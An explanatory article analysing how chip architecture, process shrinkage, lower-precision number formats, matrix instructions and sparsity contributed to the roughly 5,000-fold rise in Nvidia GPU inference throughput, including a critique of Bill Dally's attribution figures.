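# Chip architecture, process shrinkage and lower-precision numbers as sources of AI inference speedups

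## What makes one AI chip faster than another

Inference means running a trained neural network on an input, such as a question or a photograph, to compute an answer. Most inference runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for video games that also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that give the American company Nvidia more than 90 percent of GPU sales for data centres. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) reports that the inference speed of Nvidia's best single GPU rose about 5,000-fold in twelve years. Bill Dally is Nvidia's chief scientist, and his figure compares advertised speeds. The magazine IEEE Spectrum named the trend Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (NVIDIA, *Heeding Huang's Law*).

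Over those twelve years, manufacturers shrank the transistors, engineers rearranged them, and programmers switched to lower-precision numbers. Analysts disagree widely about how much each change contributed, in large part because they count different things.

### The arithmetic of a neural network

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of input numbers by weights (numbers set during training), adds up the products and passes the sums on. Each output has its own set of weights, so a layer's weights form a grid, or matrix, and the calculation is a matrix multiplication. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and needs a million multiplications each time it runs. AlexNet, the network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, had eight layers and almost 60 million weights, according to NVIDIA's (2017) white paper on its V100 chip. The largest models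 now have billions of weights.

Engineers call one multiplication followed by one addition a multiply-accumulate, or MAC, and count it as two operations. A chip carries out its MACs in time with a clock, an electrical signal that ticks hundreds of millions or billions of times a second. The advertised speed, or peak throughput, follows from a short calculation:

peak throughput = 2 × MACs per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

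The K20X, Nvidia's leading chip of 2012, had 2,688 cores and, according to Techgage, ran at 732 million cycles per second. Each core completed one multiply-accumulate (MAC) per cycle, which counts as two operations, so the chip could perform 3.94 trillion operations per second. Apart from rounding, this matches the 3.95 trillion on Nvidia's data sheet.

Five years later Nvidia added the tensor core, a unit that multiplies two small matrices in a single instruction. The first version, introduced with the V100, multiplies one 4×4 matrix by another and adds the result to a third (NVIDIA, 2017). Each of the product's 16 entries is the sum of four multiplications, so a tensor core completes 64 MACs per cycle, while an ordinary core completes one. The V100 has 640 tensor cores and a clock of 1.53 billion cycles per second, which works out to 125 trillion operations per second, about 32 times the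 K20X's rate. MACs per cycle rose 15-fold and the clock speed doubled, though the V100's MACs also used numbers half as long.

A chip can also raise its rating by skipping multiplications by zero. Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have done this with a technique called structured sparsity, which halves the computing time when at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The advertised rate doubles, but only for models whose developers have forced half of the weights to zero in that pattern. Nvidia's specifications list the A100 chip at 1,248 trillion operations per second for such models and 624 for any other.

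Peak throughput is an upper limit that Nvidia calculates by assuming the chip runs at its boost clock, its top speed, with every unit busy on every cycle. In real programs, many units sit idle, often waiting for numbers to arrive from memory. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) suggests that training neural networks might use between 20 and 70 percent of the peak, depending on the model and how engineers spread it over chips. Memory bandwidth has also improved far more slowly than arithmetic. The K20X could fetch 250 gigabytes per second from its main memory, and the B200, Nvidia's flagship of 2024, can fetch 8,000. That is a 32-fold gain, compared with a 5,000-fold gain in advertised operations per second. Del Sozzo and colleagues still use peak rates because manufacturers publish them for nearly every chip and no single benchmark covers GPUs from 2007 to 2025.

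### Transistors, silicon and electricity

MAC units are built from transistors, the microscopic switches that make up every chip. To perform more MACs per cycle, a chip needs either more transistors or a design that uses fewer for each MAC. The number of transistors available depends on how tightly the manufacturer can pack them and on the size of the die, the piece of silicon the chip occupies.

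Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a "node" and is usually named with a length in nanometres, such as 28 nm or 7 nm. Process shrinkage means moving to a newer node with smaller transistors. More of them fit in the same area, each uses less energy when it switches, and the clock can often run faster. Nvidia's M40, a 28 nm chip, has about 13 million transistors per square millimetre, while its H100, released seven years later, has about 98 million. The names are poor measurements. Density rose only from 25 million in the "16 nm" P100 to 26 million in the "12 nm" V100. NVIDIA (2022) calls the H100's process 4N, but Dally listed 5 nm as the last node beside a 2023 version of his chart that ended with the H100.

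Dies have almost stopped growing because the machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose only a limited area at once, called the reticle limit. Nvidia's dies have been close to this limit for years. The V100 measures 815 square millimetres, the A100 826 and the H100 814. For the B200, Nvidia joined two maximum-size dies that appear to software as one GPU, so part of its advantage over the H100 comes from having a second die.

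Chips have kept drawing more power, nearly all of which turns into heat that the cooling must remove. The K20X drew up to 235 watts, and the H100 draws up to 700. Dally puts the improvement in operations per unit of energy at 1,250-fold over the period when speed rose 5,000-fold, which implies that the best chip's power draw rose about fourfold.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Architecture is the way a chip's transistors are organised into arithmetic units, instructions and memories. Its effect is easiest to see between chips made on the same node. Nvidia made both the K20X and the M40 on 28 nm processes, and their speeds are rated on numbers of the same length. The M40 is 74 percent faster with only 13 percent more transistors. It has slightly more cores, which run at 1,114 million cycles per second instead of 732 million. The speedup therefore comes from the design, perhaps with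 some help from the manufacturer's growing experience with the process.

Precision, or bit width, is the number of bits a chip uses to store and multiply each number. A format's name gives its type and width. FP32 is a 32-bit floating-point number, which uses some bits for the digits and some for the scale, as in scientific notation, and INT8 is an 8-bit integer. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that halving the width usually doubles the speed, since shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less traffic to and from memory. The Quadro RTX 8000, a 2018 Nvidia workstation card that Dally calls the Q8000, reaches 130.5 trillion operations per second on its tensor cores at FP16 and 261 trillion at INT8.

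Speedups from lower precision are easy to confuse with speedups from architecture, because Nvidia tends to give its best circuits to its shortest number formats. Epoch AI therefore records the number of bits separately from the type of unit that does the arithmetic. According to the H100's preliminary specifications, its ordinary cores perform 60 trillion operations per second at FP32 and 120 trillion at FP16, while its tensor cores perform 1,000 trillion at FP16 and 2,000 trillion at FP8. The fastest of these rates is about 33 times the slowest. The drop from 32 bits to 8 accounts for a factor of four, and the tensor cores account for the remaining factor of about eight.

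Process shrinkage and architecture also overlap because a newer node provides more transistors, and the chip's designers decide how many of them go into MAC units. PC Gamer's *Nvidia drops the Pascal bomb as a Tesla P100* credits the move to 16 nm with nearly doubling the transistor count, from 8 billion in the M40 to 15.3 billion in the P100. But the number of FP32 cores rose by only 17 percent. Nvidia used many of the new transistors elsewhere, for example to more than double on-chip register storage and to increase the number of FP64 cores from 96 to 1,792. FP64 cores are meant for scientific computing and do little for neural networks.

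### Eight chips, 2012 to 2024

The eight chips in Dally's chart recur throughout the debate. The table gives his throughput figures for them. Most of the process nodes and transistor counts match a comparison by Wccftech; those for the K20X come from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Launches Tesla K40* and those for the Q8000 from TechPowerUp's *Quadro RTX 8000*.

| Chip | Year | Node | Transistors (billions) | Peak throughput (trillion operations per second) | Format behind the figure |
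|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 28 nm | 7.1 | 3.94 | FP32 |
| M40 | 2015 | 28 nm | 8.0 | 6.84 | FP32 |
| P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 15.3 | 21.2 | FP16 |
| V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 21.1 | 125 | FP16, tensor cores |
| Q8000 | 2018 | 12 nm | 18.6 | 261 | INT8, tensor cores |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 54.2 | 1,248 | INT8, with sparsity |
| H100 | 2022 | 4 nm | 80 | 4,000 | FP8, with sparsity |
| B200 | 2024 | 4 nm | 208, on two dies | 20,000 | FP4, probably with sparsity |

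Dally labels the chart's vertical axis "Int 8 TOPS", meaning trillions of INT8 operations per second, but only the figures for the Q8000, the A100 and the H100 fit that label. The H100's fits because its INT8 rate equals its FP8 rate. Dally plots the two oldest chips at their FP32 rates, the next two at FP16 and the B200 at FP4. The B200's FP4 rate is 20,000, and he gives its FP8 rate as 10,000. He does not mark the 20,000 as sparse, but he counts a twofold gain from sparsity among the sources of the 5,000-fold gain, which makes sense only if the B200's figure includes it.

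Dally's chart also doesn't always show a chip at its shortest number format. The Q8000 could already compute at INT4, and *NVIDIA Quadro RTX 8000 Specs* lists its speed in that format as 522 trillion operations per second. The A100 reaches 2,496 trillion at INT4 with sparsity. If Dally had used that figure for the A100, the step from the A100 to the H100 would have been 1.6-fold instead of 3.2-fold. The 5,000-fold total would have stayed the same, because it depends only on the first and last chips.

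### Dividing up a gain that multiplies

The speedups from separate improvements to a chip multiply, so it is awkward to say what percentage of the total each one caused. Suppose a new chip is eight times as fast as an old one because its clock runs twice as fast and it completes four times as many MACs per cycle. If the old chip's speed is 1 and we count the faster clock first, the clock adds 1 and the extra MACs add 6, so the clock accounts for a seventh of the gain. If we count the MACs first, they add 3 and the clock adds 4, so the clock accounts for four sevenths of the same gain.

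Logarithms remove the dependence on order, because they turn multiplication into addition:

log share of a factor = log(factor) ÷ log(total gain)

An eightfold gain is three doublings. One came from the clock and two came from the MACs, so their log shares are 33 and 67 percent, regardless of the order in which they are counted or the base of the logarithm. A change that slowed the chip down would have a negative share, and the shares would still add up to 100 percent.

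A large factor can look small when expressed as a log share. For example, a 25 percent log share of a 5,000-fold gain is a factor of 5,000^0.25, or about 8.4.

The same method can be applied to Nvidia's 2022 comparison of the H100 with the A100. The H100 has 22 percent more of the blocks into which Nvidia groups its cores. Each block does twice as much matrix arithmetic per clock cycle at the same precision, switching from FP16 to FP8 doubles the rate again, and the clock runs about 1.3 times as fast. Together, these changes make the H100 a little over six times as fast at matrix arithmetic. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling accounts for about 37.5 percent of the speedup, the faster clock for 14 percent and the extra blocks for 11 percent.

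Those percentages depend on how each factor is assigned to a cause and on the starting point. The doubled speed of each block could count as architecture or, in part, as process shrinkage, since the H100 has 80 billion transistors and the A100 has 54 billion. The starting point matters because the A100 could already compute with 8-bit integers at twice its FP16 rate. Measured from that rate, the H100's gain is 3.2-fold instead of sixfold, and precision's share falls from 37.5 percent to zero.

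## How narrower numbers speed up a chip

Once a chip fills the largest die that manufacturers can print and draws as much power as its cooling can remove, it can only get faster if each MAC takes less area and energy. A trillion operations per second at one picojoule (pJ, a trillionth of a joule) each draw one watt. The H100 has a limit of 700 watts, so at its FP8 rate of 2,000 trillion operations per second it can use at most 0.35 pJ per operation, including the energy for everything the chip does besides arithmetic. Shorter numbers save both area and energy, but much more in some parts of the circuit than in others.

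### Why multipliers shrink fastest

Binary multiplication works like long multiplication. The circuit multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other and adds up the results, so multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64 one-bit products and multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 1,024. A multiplier's area and energy use therefore grow roughly with the square of the numbers' width. An adder processes each bit position only once, so its area and energy use grow roughly in proportion to the width, as do those of the wires and registers that carry and hold the numbers.

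To multiply two floating-point numbers, a chip multiplies their significands, which hold the digits, and adds their exponents, which set the scale. An FP16 number has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. Its significand has 11 bits because the format leaves out a leading 1 that the hardware puts back. Multiplying two FP16 significands takes 121 one-bit products (11 × 11), while multiplying two 24-bit FP32 significands takes 576.

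In 2014 the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz published a list, which chip designers still quote, of how much energy each operation uses in a 45 nm process. Dally (2022), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, listed these energies alongside the areas of the same circuits, which a design tool had laid out for a 45 nm process.

| Format | One-bit products | Multiply, energy (pJ) | Multiply, area (µm²) | Add, energy (pJ) | Add, area (µm²) |
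|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 64 | 0.2 | 282 | 0.03 | 36 |
| INT32 | 1,024 | 3.1 | 3,495 | 0.1 | 137 |
| FP16 | 121 | 1.1 | 1,640 | 0.4 | 1,360 |
| FP32 | 576 | 3.7 | 7,700 | 0.9 | 4,184 |

The integer rows follow the rule well. INT32 is four times as wide as INT8, and its multiplier uses 15.5 times the energy and 12.4 times the area, where a square law predicts 16. Its adder uses 3.3 times the energy and 3.8 times the area. The FP32 multiplier is 4.7 times as large as the FP16 one, almost exactly the ratio of one-bit products, but uses only 3.4 times the energy. The multiplication and addition in a MAC together use 4.6 pJ in FP32 and 1.5 pJ in FP16. An INT8 multiplication followed by a 32-bit integer addition uses 0.3 pJ.

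A multiplier's size depends more on the width of the significand than on the total width of the number, so two formats of the same length can need different amounts of hardware. Google's BF16 has 16 bits, like FP16, but keeps FP32's eight exponent bits and has only an 8-bit significand. Its multiplier needs 64 one-bit products, about half as many as FP16's. Norman Jouppi of Google, in *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025), says the company's software already stored FP32 values as BF16 to save space. Google's second AI chip multiplied BF16 inputs, kept every bit of the product and did the additions in FP32. This matched the existing software's results with less multiplier hardware.

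Newer processes have lowered all of these energies. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts an FP16 operation at about 0.15 pJ in modern chips, roughly a seventh of Horowitz's figure for an FP16 multiplication. It also puts the energy needed to send one bit across a chip at 0.6 pJ, so moving an FP16 number that far takes over 60 times as much energy as calculating with it. Halving the number's width halves the energy needed to move it.

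### Eight-bit and four-bit formats

Nvidia's H100 introduced FP8, which comes in two versions. E4M3 has four exponent bits and three fraction bits, while E5M2 gives up one fraction bit for a wider range. An E4M3 significand has four bits, so a multiplication needs 16 one-bit products, a quarter as many as INT8 needs. E4M3's positive values are unevenly spaced from 1/512 to 448, whereas INT8's 256 values are evenly spaced. Before FP8, developers who wanted 8-bit inference had to calibrate or retrain their models for INT8, according to *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022), which proposed the two versions. With FP8, they can use the same number format for training and inference.

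The usual four-bit format, FP4 E2M1, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. A neural network's numbers vary far more than that, so the chip stores a scale factor alongside them and multiplies by it later. If a whole matrix shares one scale, a single large value makes most of the others round to zero. Engineers therefore give each small group of numbers its own scale.

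Nvidia researchers published one version of this idea, per-vector scaling, in 2021. *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (Dally, 2023) describes a small Nvidia test chip that uses it on 4-bit integers. Each group of 64 numbers has its own scale factor, and the whole matrix shares another. The chip multiplies two groups element by element, adds up the 64 products and applies the groups' scale once to the sum.

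The Microscaling (MX) formats, an industry standard from 2023, work in a similar way. An MXFP4 block holds 32 FP4 numbers and one 8-bit scale, which is always a power of two. Wong, Rakela and colleagues (2026), in *MIAO*, give the calculation for two blocks A and B:

dot product = scale of A × scale of B × (sum of the 32 products of their FP4 numbers)

Multiplying by a power of two only changes an exponent, so these scales take little compute to apply, but they are coarse. Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.3. The standard's rule sets the scale to 1/16, so 0.3 becomes 4.8, which rounds to 4, the nearest FP4 value, and decodes to 0.25. Nvidia's format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 and a scale that can take fractional values. With a scale of about 0.05, 0.3 becomes 6 and decodes almost unchanged. NVFP4 also applies an FP32 scale to the whole matrix. Counting the block scales, MXFP4 takes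 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

A fractional scale needs its own multiplier. Zhao, Ao and colleagues (2026), in *MX-like Tensor Core for LLM Inference with NPU Integration*, built a generator for MAC circuits and found that this extra multiplier could take up to 36 percent of the MAC's area. In a complete 4-bit system, a fractional scale added 4.6 percent to the area and 20.8 percent to the power. Dally reports an energy overhead of only 0.8 percent for scaling on Nvidia's test chip. Much of the difference probably arises because Zhao and colleagues' circuit applies a scale after every four products, while the test chip does so after every 64.

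### What stays wide

The sum of many products needs far more bits than the numbers being multiplied. Two 4-bit integers have an 8-bit product, and 64 such products can add up to a 14-bit sum. With 8-bit integers, the sum of 32 products can need 21 bits. Nvidia's test chip adds either sum to a 24-bit running total. Moving from eight bits to four cuts the one-bit products in each multiplication from 64 to 16 but leaves the final adder and the register that holds the total unchanged.

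The test chip also helps to explain why Nvidia's advertised speeds usually double when the width halves, even though the multipliers shrink by more. Each of its arithmetic units takes in 256 bits per operand, enough for 32 numbers of 8 bits or 64 of 4 bits. The chip therefore completes twice as many MACs per cycle at 4 bits as at 8. Its best measured efficiency rose from 39.1 trillion operations per second per watt at INT8 to 95.6 trillion at INT4, or 2.4 times as much. Dally's team measured both at 0.46 volts with half of the inputs equal to zero, so the ratio is more useful than the absolute figures.

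Floating-point addition also uses extra energy because the circuit has to compare the two numbers' exponents and shift the significands so that the digits line up, then shift the result back into standard form after adding. That is why an FP16 addition in Horowitz's list uses eight times the energy of a 16-bit integer addition, which uses 0.05 pJ. One way around this is to line up several products in a single wide field and add them as integers. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, that field needs 39 bits to sum four E4M3 products, although each product has only eight significant bits, and 11 bits to sum four FP4 products.

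So FP8 needs a simpler multiplier than INT8 but a more complex adder. *INT v.s. FP* (2025) notes that the same is true in general of floating-point and integer formats of equal width. According to *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023), the adder's extra circuitry outweighs the multiplier's savings. It estimates that E4M3 hardware needs 53 percent more circuitry than INT8 hardware when both add in fixed point. With an FP32 accumulator, which keeps the running total, it calls FP8 "183% less efficient", which probably means 2.8 times the circuitry.

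As the operands get shorter, the parts that don't shrink make up more of the circuit. In *Jack Unit* (2025), the significand multiplier takes up 73 percent of the area of a BF16 multiplier and 54 percent of an FP8 one. *Towards Cheaper Inference in Deep Networks with Lower Bit-Width Accumulators* (2024) cites a finding that a 32-bit accumulator uses about as much power and area as an 8-bit multiplier. In Wong and colleagues' 16 nm designs, which use MX operands and add in BF16, adding takes up more than half of each unit's area. Zhao and colleagues put the accumulator's share between 39 and 66 percent, depending on the format.

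Zhao and colleagues also compared whole systems, including on-chip storage, that ran at the same speed on a 28 nm process. The FP8 version occupied 0.708 square millimetres and used 64.5 milliwatts, while the most efficient FP4 version occupied 0.606 square millimetres and used 38.3 milliwatts. Halving the number width therefore cut power by 41 percent but area by only 14 percent. A real GPU also has to support several formats at once. Zhao and colleagues mention an earlier design that mixes FP4 and FP8 blocks and needs 3.5 times the datapath area of a single-format unit.

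Designers can reduce these costs. *FAST* (2021) describes a circuit in which 16 pairs of numbers share one floating-point accumulator. Wong and colleagues instead narrowed the accumulators. In their design, the running total passes down a column of units that each add one product, so they used shorter formats near the top, where the total is still small. This cut the area of the arithmetic units by 32 to 39 percent and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by at most 1.6 percent. The operand widths did not change, so comparing them would not show this saving.

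### Spreading the cost of an instruction

Before a chip can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers it refers to. On general-purpose processors, this overhead uses nearly all the energy. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) reports that an instruction on the ARM A-15 takes about 250 pJ, while the 16-bit integer addition it might carry out takes 0.032 pJ on the same process generation.

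GPUs have much less overhead, but it still takes more energy than a single MAC. Dally puts it at 30 pJ per instruction, using energy figures from a 45 nm process, and compares four of Nvidia's instructions.

| Instruction | What it computes | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead as Dally lists it | Overhead as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFMA | one FP16 MAC | 1.5 | 2,000% | 95% |
| HDP4A | dot product of four pairs of FP16 numbers | 6 | 500% | 83% |
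| HMMA | product of two FP16 matrices | 110 | 22% | 21% |
| IMMA | product of two INT8 matrices | 160 | 16% | 16% |

Dally appears to have switched denominators halfway down his list. His 2,000 and 500 percent are the 30 pJ divided by the energy of the arithmetic, while his 22 and 16 percent match, within rounding, the 30 pJ divided by the total energy. The last column uses the total throughout, so overhead falls from 95 percent to 16 percent, which is still a large drop but much smaller than one from 2,000 percent to 16.

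Dally's figures for the FP16 instructions agree with Horowitz's. The 1.5 pJ for one MAC is the sum of an FP16 multiplication and an FP16 addition, and the dot product uses four times as much energy. If HMMA is the instruction that the V100's tensor cores run, it completes 64 MACs, at 1.7 pJ each. The INT8 figure is harder to explain, because the Q8000's tensor cores run INT8 at twice their FP16 speed. That suggests 128 MACs per instruction and 1.25 pJ per MAC, about four times the INT8 energy implied by Horowitz's list. Dally gives neither the number of MACs nor the reason for the difference.

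Matrix multiplication suits this approach because it uses each number many times. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications but only 32 input numbers, and the number of multiplications per input grows with the size of the matrices. Google's first AI chip multiplied matrices on a 256×256 grid of units that passed numbers to their neighbours instead of returning them to memory. Jouppi says the grid uses each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per calculation more than tenfold.

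### Why the two gains don't separate

A chip gains more from shorter numbers when it uses matrix instructions. On Dally's scalar instruction, which does one MAC at a time, arithmetic accounts for 1.5 of the 31.5 pJ, so even eliminating the arithmetic energy would save less than 5 percent. On a matrix instruction, arithmetic uses most of the energy, so reducing its energy saves a great deal.

The table gives estimates of the total energy per MAC from a simple model, to show how large the effect is. The model assumes 30 pJ of overhead per instruction, Horowitz's energy figures for each MAC, and 64 MACs per matrix instruction.

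| | FP32 | FP16 | Gain from FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One MAC per instruction | 34.6 pJ | 31.5 pJ | 1.1× |
| 64 MACs per instruction | 5.1 pJ | 2.0 pJ | 2.6× |
| Gain from matrix instructions | 6.8× | 16× | 17.6× for both changes |

Together, the two changes make the chip 17.6 times as efficient. If each change had the same effect with or without the other, the gains of 1.1 and 6.8 would multiply to only 7.5. The remaining factor of 2.3 appears only when a chip has both changes, and there is no physical basis for crediting it to one or the other.

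Log shares still depend on the order of counting unless each factor stays the same size regardless of what else has changed. Here, if the engineers switch to FP16 first and add matrix instructions afterwards, precision gets 3 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If they add the matrix instructions first, precision gets 33 percent, even though the final chip is the same.

The model is crude because it assumes the same 30 pJ overhead for every instruction. Part of that overhead is the energy used to fetch operands. A real chip uses less energy to fetch an FP16 number than an FP32 number, and more to fetch a whole matrix than to fetch three numbers. The real gain from shorter numbers on scalar instructions is therefore somewhat larger than 1.1.

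Chips without matrix instructions can also benefit from short numbers, by packing several into the space of one. The P100 had no tensor cores, yet it ran FP16 at twice its FP32 rate because each core could work on two FP16 numbers in place of one FP32 number. In the model, two FP16 MACs that share one instruction use 16.5 pJ each, about half the energy of an FP32 MAC. Most of that saving comes from splitting the instruction's 30 pJ between two MACs, and little comes from the lower-energy multiplier.

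Large matrix units also depend on short numbers, because shorter numbers need smaller circuits. In Dally's list, an FP32 MAC takes up four times the area of an FP16 MAC, so a 64-MAC unit built for FP32 would need about as much silicon as four 64-MAC units built for FP16.

No Nvidia chip provides a clean test of how much matrix units alone speed up computation. The closest is the H100, whose tensor cores accept a format called TF32. Epoch AI finds that the H100 is about 7 times as fast in TF32 as in ordinary FP32. That speedup includes most of the saving from a smaller multiplier as well as the gain from matrix units, because TF32 is a 19-bit format with FP32's exponent and FP16's 11-bit significand.

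## Nvidia's account: number formats and instructions did most of the work

Short numbers and matrix instructions reinforce each other, so how to divide the credit between them depends on an accounting choice. Bill Dally has publicly divided it several times. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2023, he split a 1,000-fold gain in single-chip inference speed, from the K20X to the H100, among four causes. In November 2024 he extended the comparison to the B200, raised two of the factors and added a fifth. The table lists his factors, most of which he marks as approximate, and the log shares calculated from them.

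| Cause | K20X to H100 (2023 version) | Log share | K20X to B200 (2024 version) | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number representation | 16× | 40% | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% | 12.5× | 30% |
| Process | 2.5× | 13% | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 2× | 8% |
| Die size | not listed | | 2× | 8% |
| Product | 1,000× | 100% | 4,800× | 100% |

Process shrinkage accounts for 13 percent of both gains. Number formats and instructions together account for 77 percent of the first gain and 71 percent of the second. The 2024 factors together fall slightly short of the gain on Dally's chart, where the B200 is 5,076 times as fast as the K20X. Dally also notes that neural networks themselves have become more efficient, but leaves that improvement out of his list.

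### The case in Dally's terms

Nvidia designed the K20X for graphics and scientific computing, which need 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, so programmers ran neural networks on it in FP32. Dally considered the move to shorter formats the largest single improvement. According to IEEE Spectrum's report on the 2023 keynote, reposted by StatNano (2023), he reasoned that multiplication energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so going from 32 bits to 8 cuts it by a factor of 16. Horowitz's energy list gives a similar ratio, with an FP32 MAC taking about 15 times the energy of an INT8 one.

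Short formats also needed research before anyone could use them. According to The Next Platform (2023), Dally told Nvidia's developer conference that accuracy drops steeply if engineers simply replace 8-bit numbers with 4-bit ones. Per-vector scaling is one remedy, and optimal clipping is another. If a layer's weights run from −0.8 to 0.8, 16 evenly spaced values covering that range sit about 0.11 apart. Most weights lie close to zero, however, so the software can spread the 16 values between −0.2 and 0.2 and round every larger weight to the nearest end. The spacing falls to about 0.027, the same improvement as adding two bits. This makes a few large weights much less accurate and many small ones more accurate. Total error is lowest roughly where the clipping error on the large weights equals the rounding error on the rest.

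In a National University of Singapore lecture (*NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*), Dally (2026) estimated that clipping is worth almost two bits of precision and scaling in groups of 16 roughly one more. On this view, the move to 4-bit arithmetic was an engineering achievement, because simply rounding the numbers would have made the chip faster but the model useless.

Complex instructions are second on Dally's list because they spread the overhead of each instruction over many MACs. He says this overhead has fallen from 16 percent for the first INT8 matrix instruction to about 11 percent in the GPUs Nvidia now ships. He argues that because nearly every neural network multiplies matrices, a chip can specialise in that operation and still run models nobody had thought of when Nvidia designed it. His example is DeepSeek V3, a language model with an unusual attention mechanism (the part of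 a network that relates words to one another). DeepSeek V3 would have run badly on a chip with a particular attention method built into its hardware.

Dally says Nvidia got a threefold gain from moving from 28 nm to 4 nm, although the names of the processes suggest about sevenfold. He blames the names, which he calls "a little bit made up". The metal pitch, the distance between neighbouring wires on the chip, shrank by a factor of slightly less than three over the same nodes, and he regards that as the measurement that matters. He said that over time Nvidia gets less from each new process and more from architecture.

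The 5,000-fold gain counts the B200's two dies as one GPU, which Dally concedes was cheating a little. He puts the gain per die at 2,500-fold.

### From 317-fold to 5,000-fold

Dally listed the causes before he put numbers on them. His slides for the MLSys conference in April 2021 list number representation, complex instructions and process, as do his slides from March 2022. The 2022 slides cover a 317-fold gain over the eight years from the K20X to the A100, which Dally describes as a doubling every year. Sparsity is a label beside the A100 on that chart but is not in the list of causes.

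Figures for each source of the speedup appeared in 2023. The Next Platform's report on the spring developer conference attributes 2.5-fold of a 1,000-fold gain to "process shrinks and clock speed hikes". It splits the other 400-fold into fourfold from precision and 100-fold from architecture, very different from the figures Dally used five months later. On 23 August, Dally (2023) still listed the causes without factors in *GPUs, Deep Learning, and Chip Design*. His slides with factors of 16, 12.5, 2.5 and 2 followed on 29 August.

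All three totals are close to a doubling every year. A 317-fold gain in eight years is 8.3 doublings, 1,000-fold in ten years is ten, and 5,000-fold in twelve years is a little over twelve. The pace has held up, but the latest step relied on unusual changes. The B200 is five times as fast as the H100, with a factor of two from halving the width of the numbers and another two from adding a second die. All other improvements to the chip together account for a factor of 1.25.

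In the list, Dally's process factor accounts for nearly all of that remainder, rising from 2.5 to 3, or 1.2-fold, between the two versions. His figure for complex instructions doesn't change.

### Sparsity and Nvidia's stake in the claim

The twofold gain from sparsity is the weakest item in the list, because few models get it. Developers have to set half the weights to zero and then retrain the model so that the remaining weights compensate. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis writes that Nvidia quotes its headline speeds with a form of sparsity "which no one uses", and it treats the speed without sparsity as the real-world figure. "No one" may be too strong, but Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in his 2022 slides that saving energy through sparsity is "surprisingly difficult", because keeping track of irregularly placed zeros easily uses more energy than skipping the multiplications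 saves. Two research chips he helped design for this, EIE and SCNN, produced only marginal gains for the whole system. The fixed two-in-four pattern avoids most of that tracking, and he called it a great start.

Without sparsity, the gain from the K20X to the H100 is 500-fold, and it is smaller for work that needs longer numbers. NVIDIA says the H100 chooses between FP8 and 16-bit arithmetic layer by layer. The chip's FP16 rate without sparsity is 989 trillion operations per second, about 250 times the K20X's speed, so a model that runs entirely in FP16 can expect at most a quarter of the advertised 1,000-fold gain.

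Excluding sparsity hardly changes the ranking of the causes. Using the 2023 factors, number formats then account for 45 percent of the gain, instructions for 41 percent and process shrinkage for 15 percent. With the second die also excluded, the 2024 factors give 49, 36 and 15 percent. Whether Dally is right that process shrinkage played a small part therefore depends on how he measured its contribution.

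Nvidia has reasons to like that claim. It designs its chips and pays other companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them, and its competitors can buy the same manufacturing. If the gains came from design, Nvidia's lead rests on something competitors can't simply buy. The claim also gives customers and investors a reason to expect chips to keep improving although Moore's law, the old expectation that shrinking transistors would double performance every two years, has slowed. Nvidia's article on the keynote presents the 2.5-fold figure as a sign of how far the industry has moved from the Moore's law era, and reports Dally's confidence that Huang's law will continue. Merritt's earlier article on the company's blog, *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Highlights New AI Research in GTC Keynote*, quotes Dally calling Huang's law "the metric that matters".

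Dally also has a more personal stake, since the research group he leads developed the clipping and per-vector scaling methods behind the 4-bit format. His factors can still be compared with Nvidia's published specifications, and their total is consistent with those figures.

### What the process factor measures

Nvidia's specifications give a second breakdown of the same 1,000-fold gain, into MACs per cycle, clock speed and sparsity, with no judgement about causes.

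NVIDIA's *Tesla K20X GPU Accelerator* confirms the K20X's 2,688 cores and 732 MHz clock. For the H100, NVIDIA gives an FP8 rate of 3,958 trillion operations per second with sparsity, or 1,979 trillion without. The H100 has 528 tensor cores, each of which completes 1,024 FP8 MACs per cycle, so the chip completes 540,672. Dividing the rate without sparsity by twice that number gives a clock of 1.83 GHz. The H100 thus completes 201 times as many MACs per cycle as the K20X, on a clock that runs 2.5 times as fast, and sparsity doubles the result:

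201 × 2.5 × 2 = 1,005

Dally's factors for number formats and instructions multiply to 200. His sparsity factor is 2, and his process factor is 2.5, exactly the ratio of the clock speeds, so "process" in the 2023 list probably means only the faster clock. The Next Platform's wording, which mentions clock speed hikes, fits that reading, but Nvidia's slides don't define the factor.

Dally has since given a different explanation. He said in his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture that he used performance per watt to decide how much to attribute to process. His 2022 slides also suggest that he may well have had energy in mind all along. He discussed capacitance under "Process" and predicted a further gain of 2 to 2.5 from it, and capacitance determines how much energy a transistor and its wires use when they switch. The lecture is not precise evidence, though, because he gave it nearly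 three years after publishing the 2.5 and was explaining the later figure of 3. He was also speaking loosely, and credited the M40's generation with a dot-product instruction that his 2022 slides list under the P100's.

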